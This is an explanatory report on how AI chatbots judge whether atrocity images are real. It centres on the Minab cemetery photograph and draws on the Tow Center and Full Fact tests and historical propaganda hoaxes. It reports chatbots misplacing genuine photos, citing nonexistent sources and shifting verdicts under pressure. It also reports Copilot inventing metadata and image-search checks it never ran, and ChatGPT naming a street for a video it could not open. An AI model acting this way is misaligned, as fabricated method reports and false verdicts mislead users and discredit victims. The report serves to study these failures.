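# How AI assistants should judge the authenticity of real evidence of atrocities

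## What a user is asking when they ask whether atrocity evidence is fake

People who come across a photograph of a massacre now often ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok whether it is real. They also ask about videos, sound recordings and written accounts by witnesses. Some of this material is fabricated, since anyone can now generate a plausible war picture in seconds. But assistants have also told users, confidently and wrongly, that genuine pictures came from another country or another year. Nobody has settled how an assistant ought to answer. A photograph from southern Iran illustrates most of the difficulties.

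### The Minab cemetery photograph

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli attacks on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab. Within the week, Iranian state media reported 168 dead; later counts lowered the toll to 156, including 120 schoolchildren. A few days after the strike, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of a cemetery. It shows small graves in rows of twenty, with more than sixty already dug and dozens more marked out in chalk. A few groups of people stand nearby.

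Tess McClure described chatbots' answers about the photograph in a Guardian article of 17 March 2026, whose headline ends "Why did AI say it wasn't real?" Gemini, Google's assistant, placed the scene in Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, at a burial of victims of the 2023 earthquakes. Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, placed it at Rorotan cemetery in Jakarta in July 2021, at a mass burial of Covid-19 victims. Both answers cited sources that either did not exist or did not contain the picture. Gemini's answer also changed with each challenge. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, lists both answers in *Incident 1493* as false claims about an authentic photograph.

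People made the same mistakes without any visible help. Shashank Shekhar Jha, an Indian lawyer with a large following, said on 3 March that the picture showed Indonesia during Covid, in a post that more than 600,000 people saw. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora instead called the photograph AI-generated. Within days, the picture had at least three false origins: Turkey, Indonesia and AI generation.

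Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, checked Jha's claim. Its staff ran a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, and found the photograph on the Reuters website, dated 2 March and credited to Iranian sources. This showed little beyond who had supplied it. They then compared a picture of the burial site from Iran's embassy in India with an image of Minab's cemetery on Google Maps, and the two matched.

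Human Rights Watch (2026) examined satellite and aerial images of the Minab Hermud cemetery, about 3.5 kilometres from the school. Satellite images from 1 March, less than 24 hours after the attack, showed soil preparation in one plot, and by 4 March rows of fresh graves filled the upper half of that plot. In aerial imagery that appeared on 2 March, its researchers counted at least 100 new grave sites, 83 of them being dug with heavy machinery. The satellite images came from Planet Labs, an American company, so this part of the confirmation did not depend on the word of the Iranian government, which had an obvious interest in the picture.

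The researchers checked where the ground was and when somebody had dug it up, without looking for traces of AI. A detector, software that estimates whether a file was generated by AI, could have classified the photograph as real without disproving either the Turkish or the Indonesian story.

### Three questions in one

"Is this fake?" sounds like a single question, and a user in a hurry means it as one. It runs together three:

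- Is the file an authentic recording? That is, did a device capture it from a real scene, and has it escaped any alteration that changes its meaning?
- Is the caption claim true? The caption claim is whatever someone asserts about the recording: where and when it was made, what it shows, who was responsible.
- Does the material prove the alleged crime, and prove who committed it?

For the Minab photograph, the answer to the first question is yes. Gemini and Grok both correctly treated it as a real photograph of real graves, but they misjudged the caption. That is still a false "fake" verdict, which in this report means any answer that calls authentic evidence AI-generated, staged, or taken at another place or time. To a bereaved parent in Minab, there is little difference between "a computer made this" and "this is Jakarta".

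Araghchi's caption said the graves were for "more than 160 innocent young girls". The evidence supports the place, date and occasion, but gives less support to the number and description of the dead. The lists of names that Human Rights Watch examined included boys, women and men, and its researchers could not verify that all of the roughly 100 graves were for people killed at the school. An assistant that answered "yes, it's real" would endorse a detail that the evidence contradicts, but answering "no" because of that detail would deny a mass burial that took place.

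The photograph shows a row of graves, so it provides almost no evidence on the third question, who carried out the strike. That evidence came from other sources and took months to emerge. On 7 March, Human Rights Watch argued that the attackers had used accurate guided munitions, not a stray weapon, citing the small round entry holes in several roofs and the number of separate buildings hit. At that point neither the United States nor Israel had claimed the strike, and the Israeli military told the organisation that it was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. President Trump said the same day that Iran had done it. In September, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review said that some personnel had known within hours that the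 United States had hit the school. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that month that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime.

Knowing who carried out the attack does not settle the legal question. Human Rights Watch called it unlawful in March but asked for an investigation into whether it was a war crime, because a war crime requires criminal intent, meaning that someone acted deliberately or recklessly. Images taken from above a cemetery cannot show what a commander knew about a building.

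A picture can also be fake when the event behind it is real. Another picture from the same week showed mourners leaning over body bags, supposedly the parents of the Minab children, and a British member of parliament was among those who shared it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, consulted the forensics specialist Siwei Lyu, who found identical portraits repeated on several shrouds and smears where faces should have been. He concluded that AI had generated the picture. The earliest account that Full Fact could find behind it had said the same and explained that the image was symbolic. The school strike was real, however. Answering only "fake" is correct about the file, but a reader may well take it to mean that no children died.

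Real footage can also be used to send a false message. In May 2025, a video from an aid site in Rafah run by the US- and Israeli-backed Gaza Humanitarian Foundation showed people in line cheering for food. Many viewers called it AI-generated, but the forensics expert Hany Farid found no signs that it was. Alimardani and Rigot accept the footage as authentic but object to its use as propaganda meant to suggest that Palestinians welcomed the foundation.

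### How an assistant can reach an answer

An assistant can reach an answer in four main ways. These fail differently, and the user often cannot tell from the reply which one the assistant used.

An assistant can inspect the picture. This can mean looking for the kinds of faults Lyu listed, or it can mean geolocation, which is finding where a recording was made by matching visible features to maps and other images. Assistants can help with this and still mislead. In Full Fact's *From London to Java*, ChatGPT supplied coordinates for a misdescribed viral video. They led to a street view outside a school in Indonesia that matched a different clip in the same compilation, but not the video in question. The fact-checkers discovered this because they double-checked everything ChatGPT gave them.

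The assistant can also answer from patterns learned in training. A model's training data ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff. A model with a cutoff before March 2026 was not trained on the Minab photograph, but its training data probably included many pictures and descriptions of mass burials in Turkey and Indonesia. That would explain both wrong answers, though an outsider cannot confirm it. Tal Hagin, an open-source analyst, told PolitiFact that chatbots' accuracy depends on "the quality and recency of the data they're trained on" and on how the user words the question.

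An assistant with internet access can search, but searching by description is different from searching by image match. A search by description puts the picture into words, such as "aerial view of freshly dug graves in rows", and finds pages that contain those words, but many cemeteries fit that description. A search by image match looks for copies of the picture itself, as Alt News did. The German broadcaster DW used the same method to trace a picture of a girl, which Grok had placed in Iraq, to an Associated Press photographer in Gaza. Either kind of search can also return a false debunking, and on 3 March Jha's post was easier to find than any careful check of it.

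Searching also depends on someone having already checked the claim. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about circulating claims just before publishing its own fact checks, and again afterwards. Grok and one Gemini model accepted the false funeral picture as real, and both belong to product families that had also misplaced the genuine graves. Some wrong answers were corrected once there was a fact check to find, but others stayed wrong. OpenAI pointed out that the testers had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. An assistant that receives only a link may never have seen the picture it is describing. Google pointed out that the testers had used out-of-date models through a developer channel.

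The last route is to read origin data in the file. This can be a watermark, a hidden signal that a generator leaves in its output, or content credentials, which are signed data that record the file's origin and later edits. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* used a SynthID watermark to show that a supposed tribute to the Minab children came from OpenAI's tools. Finding such a mark is good evidence of a file's origin, but its absence is much weaker evidence, because not every generator leaves one and platforms often strip attached origin data from uploaded files.

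### Weighing a clue

Whichever route an assistant takes, it ends up with clues of varying strength, and it needs some way to combine them with what it knew beforehand. Two quantities do this. The base rate is the share of fakes among items of the same kind, before anyone examines the particular item. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the item is fake than if it is authentic. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, joins them most simply when the probabilities are written as odds:

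odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Alimardani and Rigot describe a case that shows what the formula is for. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being AI-generated. Their evidence was the garbled English embroidered on his blanket, since image generators are known for garbling text. But mass-produced textiles also carry garbled English in places where English is used as decoration.

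Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five pictures of this kind is fake, so the initial odds of a fake are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that garbled lettering appears in 30% of the fakes and 5% of the authentic pictures. The likelihood ratio is 30 ÷ 5 = 6, which raises the odds to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 and makes the probability of a fake 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%. Then someone who knows the local markets points out that such lettering appears in 20% of authentic pictures with blankets like the one in the picture. The ratio falls to 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5, the updated odds to 0.375, and the probability to about 27%. The probability fell because garbled lettering is more common in authentic pictures of such blankets than first assumed, which no one could learn by examining this picture alone.

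The formula also explains why the satellite images from Minab were such strong evidence. If the caption was right about the place and date, the images were almost certain to show fresh graves in that plot in the first days of March. If the photograph came from Jakarta in 2021, finding those graves in Minab would have been an extraordinary coincidence. The ratio between these probabilities is so large that even a determined sceptic should have accepted the caption. That ratio applies only to the caption, though. Each of the three questions needs its own odds, because a high rate of fakes among war pictures is no evidence about who fired a missile.

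### Five views of what an assistant should do

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about how an assistant should reply. Some think it should give no verdict, because its errors are too frequent and too persuasive, and should send the user to professional verifiers. Others want it to treat every shocking picture as unproven until there is positive evidence that it is real. A third group would presume witnesses genuine unless there is a specific sign of fabrication, partly to deny wrongdoers the liar's dividend, the advantage they gain when known fakes make real evidence easier to dismiss. Under the open-source approach, the assistant would work as an investigator does, matching places, dates and independent sources, and report how much it could confirm. Still others would base trust on a file's recorded origin, using a signed history that begins in the camera.

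## The view that assistants should not give a verdict

Forensic analysts and fact-checkers have made the main case for this view. They object to an assistant giving a verdict because the person who receives it usually cannot tell whether the assistant checked anything. They seldom object to an assistant that helps with a check, and some of them use chatbots at work.

Hany Farid, the forensics expert who examined the Rafah aid-site video, made this argument in the NPR report *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (Michigan Public, 2025). He finds chatbots good at recognising objects, such as the cars and building styles typical of a place. But he says users are "just asking to be lied to" if they don't know when a chatbot is good and have no classical forensic techniques to check its answers.

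Farid gave the example of a photograph of National Guard members sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted in June 2025. Some people said AI had made it. Others gave it to ChatGPT, which labelled it fake, and word spread that the governor had been caught sharing a fake image. Farid's team then authenticated the photograph. ChatGPT's answer had given the doubters what looked like a test result to support their suspicion. Farid also noticed that people submit the pictures that do not fit the story they want to tell.

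An assistant can give different verdicts on the same evidence, so a partisan of either side can keep asking until they get the one they want, then post a screenshot of it. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, tabulated more than 300 replies by Grok about one AI-generated video of a bombed airport. According to Michigan Public, one reply said that the video "likely shows real damage" and another that it was "likely not authentic".

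Experiments suggest that such verdicts change people's beliefs. An abstract posted by the University of Pittsburgh for a talk by David Rand describes a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which chatbot fact checks shifted beliefs about as much as professional ones do in other studies. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), participants believed true headlines less when a language model wrongly labelled them false. The model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines, but its fact checks did not improve participants' overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

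Experts attribute the errors to the way language models produce probable text. A paragraph about odd shadows and unnatural hands is a probable answer when someone asks whether a picture is fake, whether or not the picture has either. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, described the worst answers he saw as the model "falling back on its general functionality as a linguistic engine". Rossine Fallorina of the Sigla Research Center went further in an AFP report carried by RNZ (2025), saying that the models "are programmed only to mimic well". AFP had found that Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both accepted a protest picture generated by Gemini as genuine. Fallorina's conclusion is too sweeping, since a system that generates images might also learn to recognise generated ones, though how well it does so has to be measured.

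### The Tow Center's ten photographs

Caulfield was commenting on a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which CJR published as *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). The Tow Center tested seven chatbots: two ChatGPT models (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. It gave each one ten pictures by agency photojournalists, showing the kinds of news events that often attract misinformation, and asked whether each picture was real, who took it, and where and when. A fact-checker could have found these answers fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search.

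An answer counted as fully correct if it got the location, date and photographer right. Of the 280 queries, 14 (5%) received a fully correct answer. GPT-5's answers were fully correct just over a quarter of the time, so if the queries were spread evenly across models, most of the 14 came from GPT-5.

The standard is severe, since someone who wants to know whether a massacre happened doesn't need the photographer's name. The chatbots were better at identifying places than dates, and better at dates than names. Their mistakes on the simpler question of whether a photograph is real are more worrying. All seven called at least one of these authentic photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high misjudged six this way. GPT-5 called a Reuters picture of destruction in Gaza AI-generated on the grounds that it had found no published copy. Sometimes a chatbot called the downloaded file AI-generated and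 a screenshot of the same picture real, or the reverse.

All ten photographs were authentic, so the test could not measure how often a chatbot would catch a fake. A chatbot that answered "real" every time would have scored perfectly on that question. Ten pictures are also too few to give a dependable error rate. On the other hand, these pictures were easy to check because news organisations had published them widely with credits. A video that a villager filmed on a phone that morning is unlikely to have that kind of record.

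Much of the chatbots' trouble with places and dates came from how they searched. With the occasional exception of GPT-5, they searched using written descriptions of the image, which they refined as results came in. An image-matching tool such as TinEye uses a digital fingerprint of the picture's colours, shapes, textures and patterns, and a description leaves out most of that detail. The o4-mini-high model mistook a Moroccan kitchen wrecked by the 2023 earthquake for a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, because the description "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both.

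A search result that fits the words is nearly as probable if the kitchen is Moroccan as if it is Ukrainian. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and finding it should hardly change anyone's mind. An exact copy of the picture is much stronger evidence. If a newspaper printed the picture before the event described in the caption, the caption is false.

Chatbots can identify a photograph from visual clues. Perplexity used a Spanish-style number plate, stucco buildings and muddy brown water to work out the place and date of a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia, then searched for photographers until it found the right one. This was the only one of the ten photographs it got fully right. Grok noticed many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach" and decided that the flood was in Venice, Italy. Chatbots often based later steps in their reasoning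 on an early mistake like this one.

Copilot's answer about a photograph of the Myanmar earthquake was wrong in a way that is harder for users to guard against. It said it had extracted the file's metadata, run the picture through three reverse image search services, used a shadow-analysis tool from the investigative group Bellingcat, and consulted US copyright records. The upload was a screenshot that contained no such metadata, and the Tow Center judged the whole report an invention. Copilot concluded that a John Smith had taken the picture on 23 June 2025 at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. That conclusion is obviously absurd, but the same invented tests would have persuaded most readers if the place and date had been plausible.

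### Full Fact's trial

Full Fact began its before-and-after trial in February 2026. For each claim, its reporters wrote a neutral question that an ordinary reader might ask, and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before the fact check appeared and six after.

Several of the errors concerned the war in the Middle East. Grok said that a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv under Iranian missiles. ChatGPT mistook a video-game clip for real footage of Israel's missile defences, and a scene from an Egyptian television series for footage of an Israeli soldier knocked down by a blast. When asked about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, it said the clip matched footage that the Israeli outlet N12 first posted on 26 October 2024, and it named the street in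 Tel Aviv where the fire had supposedly happened. This answer has the same fault as Copilot's report, because the detail makes it seem that someone had checked the video.

In most of the 39 cases, a chatbot accepted something false. In one clear exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, and did so again after the fact check appeared. This imbalance arose because Full Fact asked about claims it was about to debunk. The Tow Center had used only authentic pictures. A chatbot that usually answered "fake" would have failed the Tow Center's test and done well in Full Fact's, so neither result shows whether assistants more often accept false material or reject real material. Full Fact also did not say how many questions it had asked, so the 39 cases do not give an error rate.

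OpenAI objected to the use of links and also said that Full Fact had used OpenAI's programming interface, which does not reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience. Google complained that the models were out of date and said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". X did not respond.

OpenAI's point about links is fair, so the trial provides little evidence of how well ChatGPT reads images. But a chatbot that could not open the video should have said so instead of naming a street in Tel Aviv. Google's retest took place after Full Fact had got in touch, when Gemini could already find the fact checks online, so it cannot show what Gemini would have said on the first day. Neither test covered models released since the middle of 2026.

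### What a refusal costs

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reports in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* that leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions about the news in August 2024 and none in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of answers that repeated false information almost doubled, to 35%. NewsGuard links both changes to web search, which let the chatbots answer more questions but also exposed them to unreliable sources. These findings partly support the case for refusing to give a verdict, but an audit of repeated falsehoods doesn't measure what is lost when a chatbot declines to confirm something true.

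That loss may be large, because people often ask about things that are true. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) classified 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X and found that 17.8% were requests for verification. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Among the posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true, and 50.8% of those about war and geopolitics. Grok's verdicts may be wrong, though in a sample, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts it could resolve. Only about 5% of the answered requests concerned the authenticity of an image or video, so these figures are only a rough guide to the pictures discussed here. Still, they suggest that a post someone doubts is about as likely to be accurate as false.

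Refusing to give a verdict and sending the user to a professional works poorly when a post is accurate. Wack and Warren looked at fact checks from 39 organisations and found that only 8% of the verdicts were "true". Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, cannot display notes that vouch for a post, so the public saw none of the 2,981 such notes that contributors wrote on the posts in the study. When X did display a note, it typically appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok, whose median reply took 59 seconds. Professionals may therefore never confirm a survivor's genuine video, even though the accusation against it is public.

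An uncertain answer can also change what readers believe. In the 2023 headline experiment, people believed false headlines more after the model said it was unsure about them. "This massacre video is AI-generated" is itself a false headline when the video is authentic, so a vague reply could strengthen the accusation. The experiment used American political headlines and an early model, so we can't be confident that its result applies to war footage, but it does show that refusing to give a verdict is not automatically neutral.

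The last reply is that models have improved. GPT-5 did much better than the other chatbots in the Tow Center's test, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a true image search. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), compared Grok's public bot with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. The bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while they agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its programming interface did better than the bot. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, interprets the research as showing that Grok may be right more often than wrong across many answers, but strongly advises against trusting a single answer about fast-moving news or conflict imagery. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly reports mixed results from this year's war, with Grok sometimes missing manipulated material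 and sometimes answering accurately and citing professional fact-checkers.

Those cited answers point to a milder form of the no-verdict view, in which an assistant declines to judge a picture from its own impression but still passes on a named investigator's finding, with a link. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a study from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, gives this some support. Models in the study performed poorly even with reasoning and web search, but improved when given high-quality, curated evidence. Most of the experts' objections don't apply to this milder form, because the user can check the source. It works least well in the first few hours after an event, when the most people are asking and nobody has published a finding.

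### What developers' published rules ask for

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published rules that bear on this view, but none of the passages below deals specifically with war images. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under one of its principles, "Seek the truth together", models should help users make their own decisions and be objective by default. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules of an earlier version with their rank. "Do not lie" and "Avoid factual, reasoning, and formatting errors" are user-level rules, while "Express uncertainty" is a guideline, one of the defaults that are easiest to override.

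Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives more detailed guidance. It asks Claude to convey exactly as much confidence as it has, even where the evidence conflicts with the position of an official body. It calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice" and treats them as a breach of honesty. It also says Claude should never assume that an unhelpful response is automatically safe. On political subjects, Claude should be even-handed and offer several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, but remain factually accurate even when the topic is sensitive. Both a blanket refusal to discuss atrocity evidence and a confident verdict of "fake" after a glance would break these rules. The constitution also tells Claude not to lie about itself or its reasoning, which would rule out a report like Copilot's.

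xAI has given Grok a different emphasis, through the system prompt, the set of instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. Prompts that the company released in May 2025 told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical", according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a repost of an article from The Verge. Fortune (2025) reported that a prompt from about the same time warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, and that a July version told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces that sentence from the Grok 4 prompt. For controversial questions, as the programmer Simon Willison found, Grok 4 was also to search for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders", and could make politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". Later that month xAI added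 that responses must stem from Grok's "independent analysis", a change that Willison (2025) noted.

The rule about all parties is clearly useful in a war, where each side publishes selectively. But the force accused of a massacre is one of the parties and can easily deny it, so a model that counts viewpoints will find a dispute after every atrocity. The rule about the media, read carefully, covers only opinions, though a model that applied it loosely would discount the news agencies that took many of the authentic pictures. "Independent analysis" directly contradicts the no-verdict view, since it requires the model to use its own judgement where forensic experts trust that judgement least.

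Practice can fall well short of published rules. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Grok declined to answer on only 2.1% of the posts.

### What a useful refusal would contain

When Alt News asked Grok whether it was dependable for fact checks, Grok replied that it was "not a fully dependable standalone source". That disclaimer applies equally to every answer, so it does not help the user judge a particular picture. In NPR's 2025 trial, Claude said it could not authenticate the material either way. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one image did not come from the current conflict, but then attributed it to the wrong military operations. The best answer would have said only that the image was not from the current conflict.

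In the first days of March 2026, an assistant might usefully have declined to give a verdict on the Minab cemetery photograph by saying that it could not confirm where or when the picture was taken. It could also have said whether it had received the image itself or only a link, and whether it had searched for copies or only for similar descriptions. It could have added that its failure to confirm the picture was not evidence of fakery, and that the people who placed the scene in Jakarta had offered no matching photograph from there. It could then have named a check that would settle the question, such as comparing the layout of the plot with a map of Minab's cemetery or looking for satellite images from that week. Caulfield thinks a chatbot's reasoning is valuable mainly because it can offer "a place or a clue you can go verify".

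Language models have difficulty reliably reporting which checks they have run on an image. A model can invent an image search just as it can invent a metadata examination, even when asked to be candid about its method. The software around the model, however, records which tools actually ran. A developer could show that record beside the answer, so that a user would see "no image search performed" even if the answer described one.

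## The view that assistants should doubt first

People who want an assistant to doubt until it has positive evidence of authenticity can point to the courts. Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever offers a photograph to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they say it is. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators, asks for more when a decision has serious consequences: authenticated source records, corroboration through an independent channel, and a review before anyone acts. Going to war is such a decision, and false atrocity stories have helped persuade people to support it.

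The comparison with courts gives weaker support for doubting first than it seems to. Rule 901 sets a low bar. Someone who was at the scene can usually meet it by testifying that the photograph shows what they saw. If nobody can do that, the judge excludes the photograph without finding that it was forged. An assistant that answers "probably fake" because nobody has authenticated a picture therefore goes further than a court would.

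A stronger argument for doubting first is that images are now easy to forge. In December 2025, Chomnalez and Rubinson asked Google's Nano Banana Pro to illustrate 30 false claims about politicians, public health and brands, and it illustrated all 30 (*Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*). In *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026), Ye, Li and colleagues asked four commercial generators to present each of 1,000 false claims, some about military operations, in ten formats, such as a newspaper page, a phone alert or a documentary photograph. An attempt counted as a success only if a language model gave the result full marks for conveying the claim. With plain requests that didn't try to get around safeguards, the average success rate was about 74%.

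Documentary photographs, the format closest to atrocity evidence, had much lower rates of between 17% and 24% for three of the generators, though the rate for xAI's was 75%. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a sign of stronger safeguards. Part of the gap may instead arise because the false claim can appear as a headline on a newspaper page, while a photograph without words can rarely show who did what. The photographs that those three generators did produce averaged about four out of five, and a forger could add the false claim in a caption.

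Forgers can also make sets of pictures. According to Wu and colleagues, Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and can keep five characters consistent, so several invented pictures can seem to corroborate one another. A professional credit doesn't prove that a picture is authentic either. DW reported that many photo agencies blocked a supplier called SalamPix, or told clients to remove its pictures, after AI-manipulated images came to light.

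### The Kuwaiti incubators

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. On 10 October, a 15-year-old girl who gave only the name Nayirah told a caucus of the US Congress that she had volunteered at al-Addan hospital, south of Kuwait City. She said that Iraqi soldiers had taken babies out of incubators, taken the incubators and left the babies "on the cold floor to die". Amnesty International supported a version of the story with 312 deaths. President George Bush repeated the story, and several senators cited it when Congress authorised war in January 1991. In Australia, the story reportedly led several Labor senators to drop their opposition to joining the coalition.

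Middle East Watch's *Kuwait's "Stolen" Incubators* (1992) describes how the incubator story was discredited. The organization, a division of Human Rights Watch, sent a team to Kuwait in March 1991, just after liberation. The team visited the hospitals, interviewed staff, and read morgue and cemetery records. Most accounts placed the deaths at the Maternity Hospital, but all of its incubators were still there, including some that staff had hidden from the Iraqis in a partitioned-off office. Kuwait had about 200 incubators, and in early August 1990 probably not many more than a fifth of those at the Maternity Hospital were in use.

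The story might have come from burials recorded at al-Rigga cemetery. On 24 August 1990, workers there buried thirty infants, more than in a normal month. Nineteen had died before the invasion, and their bodies had stayed in hospital morgues while families and staff fled the country.

The witnesses also proved unreliable. Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States, which became public only around the start of 1992. Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm, had organised her appearance for a group funded by the Kuwaiti government. Another witness told the UN Security Council that he was a surgeon and had buried forty babies taken from incubators. He was an orthodontist, and he later said he did not know where the bodies had come from.

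Many other reports about the occupation were true. Iraqi forces killed hundreds of people without trial and detained more than ten thousand. Staff at al-Addan told Middle East Watch that Iraqi forces had executed two hospital employees and five young volunteers on suspicion of armed resistance. Doctors also said that newborn babies had died for lack of trained staff and supplies.

A few people doubted the incubator story in time, and with good reason. On 17 January 1991, as the bombing began, an article in the Los Angeles Times (1991) questioned whether any hospital in Kuwait was likely to have so many incubators, when a major hospital in Los Angeles had 13. Alexander Cockburn recalled in the London Review of Books' *Human Rights and Wrongs* that he became interested in the story when he noticed that human rights groups were describing many Iraqi abuses in detail but treating this one with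 caution. Had those groups doubted everything Kuwaitis told them as much as they doubted the incubator story, they would also have doubted the reports of executions, which were true.

### The bodies at Timișoara

On 17 December 1989, government forces opened fire on demonstrators in the Romanian city of Timișoara. Within days, East German, Hungarian and Yugoslav news agencies reported thousands of deaths, and one oddly exact figure, 4,632, spread worldwide. On 22 December, the day the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled, foreign crews filmed naked bodies laid out in the mud of the city's paupers' cemetery. Reporters presented them as victims of the Securitate, the secret police.

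Those people had died before the protests began, and residents had dug them up. The stitched wounds that looked like torture were autopsy scars. This did not become clear until late January 1990, according to International Business Times' *Misinformation Archives*, an AFP retrospective. The reported death toll was also wrong. *Mass-media și misterul celor „4 632“ de morţi de la Timișoara* (Szabo, 2014) puts the number of deaths in official documents at 107.

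The false mass grave came partly from a real cover-up. On the night of 18 December, prosecutors, Securitate officers and police took the bodies of 43 shooting victims from the county hospital's morgue to Bucharest and had them cremated to destroy evidence. The victims' families did not know this, and grieving relatives demanded the digging at the paupers' cemetery. Romeo Balan, a prosecutor in the city at the time, thinks the relatives' search explains the scene better than a plot to discredit the regime.

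Hungarian television reporters later said they had doubted the figure of 4,632 at the time, which had come by telephone from a refugee in Budapest. They broadcast it anyway because they knew how the Securitate worked and expected the worst.

The embarrassment then made real evidence harder to publish. In mid-January 1990, searchers opened a genuine mass grave in the city's Heroes' Cemetery, and Szabo found that only two or three publications took an interest. The Archive of the Romanian Revolution of December 1989 argues that the inflated death tolls, and their later exposure, have tended to obscure the fact that a massacre took place. More than twenty years later, a French general, Dominique Delawarde, cited Timișoara while suggesting that reports of the August 2013 chemical attack in Syria were manipulation. UN inspectors had confirmed the use of sarin there.

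### The corpse factory and the reports from Poland

In April 1917, *The Times* and the *Daily Mail* falsely reported that a German factory was boiling down the country's own dead soldiers for fat. *The German Corpse Factory* (Neander, 2013) traces the story to Belgian and French rumours, combined with a deliberate mistranslation of a German war correspondent's report. The report had mentioned a plant that processed *Kadaver*, meaning animal carcasses. Germany did have such plants, and the British blockade had left it short of fat.

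On 24 November 1925, the war secretary told Parliament why officials in London had thought they had confirmation that Germany was rendering human bodies (Hansard, 1925). British forces had captured a German army order on delivering *Kadaver* to the plants, and the War Office found dictionaries in which the word could also mean human bodies. But an army that rendered only dead horses would have issued the same order, so its likelihood ratio was close to one and it confirmed only that the plants existed.

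The story collapsed after Brigadier-General Charteris, wartime head of intelligence at British army headquarters in France, said in New York in October 1925 that he had invented it. He denied this when he got home. On 2 December, the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that the German government had assured him the story never had any foundation, and that he accepted this. His answer, as Hansard (1925) prints it, contains neither a formal apology nor an admission that Allied propagandists had made the story up, although Neander describes the outcome as both.

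Historians still disagree about how deliberate the story was. Neander calls it a master hoax of British propaganda, while Adrian Gregory argues that most such stories began as rumours that newspapers picked up. According to a publisher's description of another history of the affair, on the website of the retailer Mighty Ape, British propaganda experts opposed using the story because it was obviously false.

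The German army had committed real atrocities in the same war. The historians John Horne and Alan Kramer counted about 6,400 civilians it deliberately killed in Belgium and France in 1914. Allied propaganda mixed these killings with made-up stories, such as the bayoneting of Belgian babies, and many people who later learned that those stories were false stopped believing in the real killings too.

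That disbelief was still there in September 1942, when a telegram from Switzerland reported that the Germans had murdered about a hundred thousand Jews from the Warsaw ghetto and were making soap and fertiliser from the bodies. The mass murder was real, but the soap factories were a legend that obviously resembled the corpse story of 1917. In August 1943, the chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, wrote that the reports from Poland reminded him of that story, "a grotesque lie". An American Protestant magazine, *The Christian Century*, drew the same parallel in September 1944, after news from the liberated Majdanek camp had made headlines worldwide.

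Neander concludes that the soap claims undermined the reports and delayed action that might have saved many lives. The documents show that influential people made the comparison, but not how much more governments would have done without it. Not everyone who remembered 1917 drew the same lesson. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, wrote in his diary that the new horror was "a good deal more likely to be true" than the old one.

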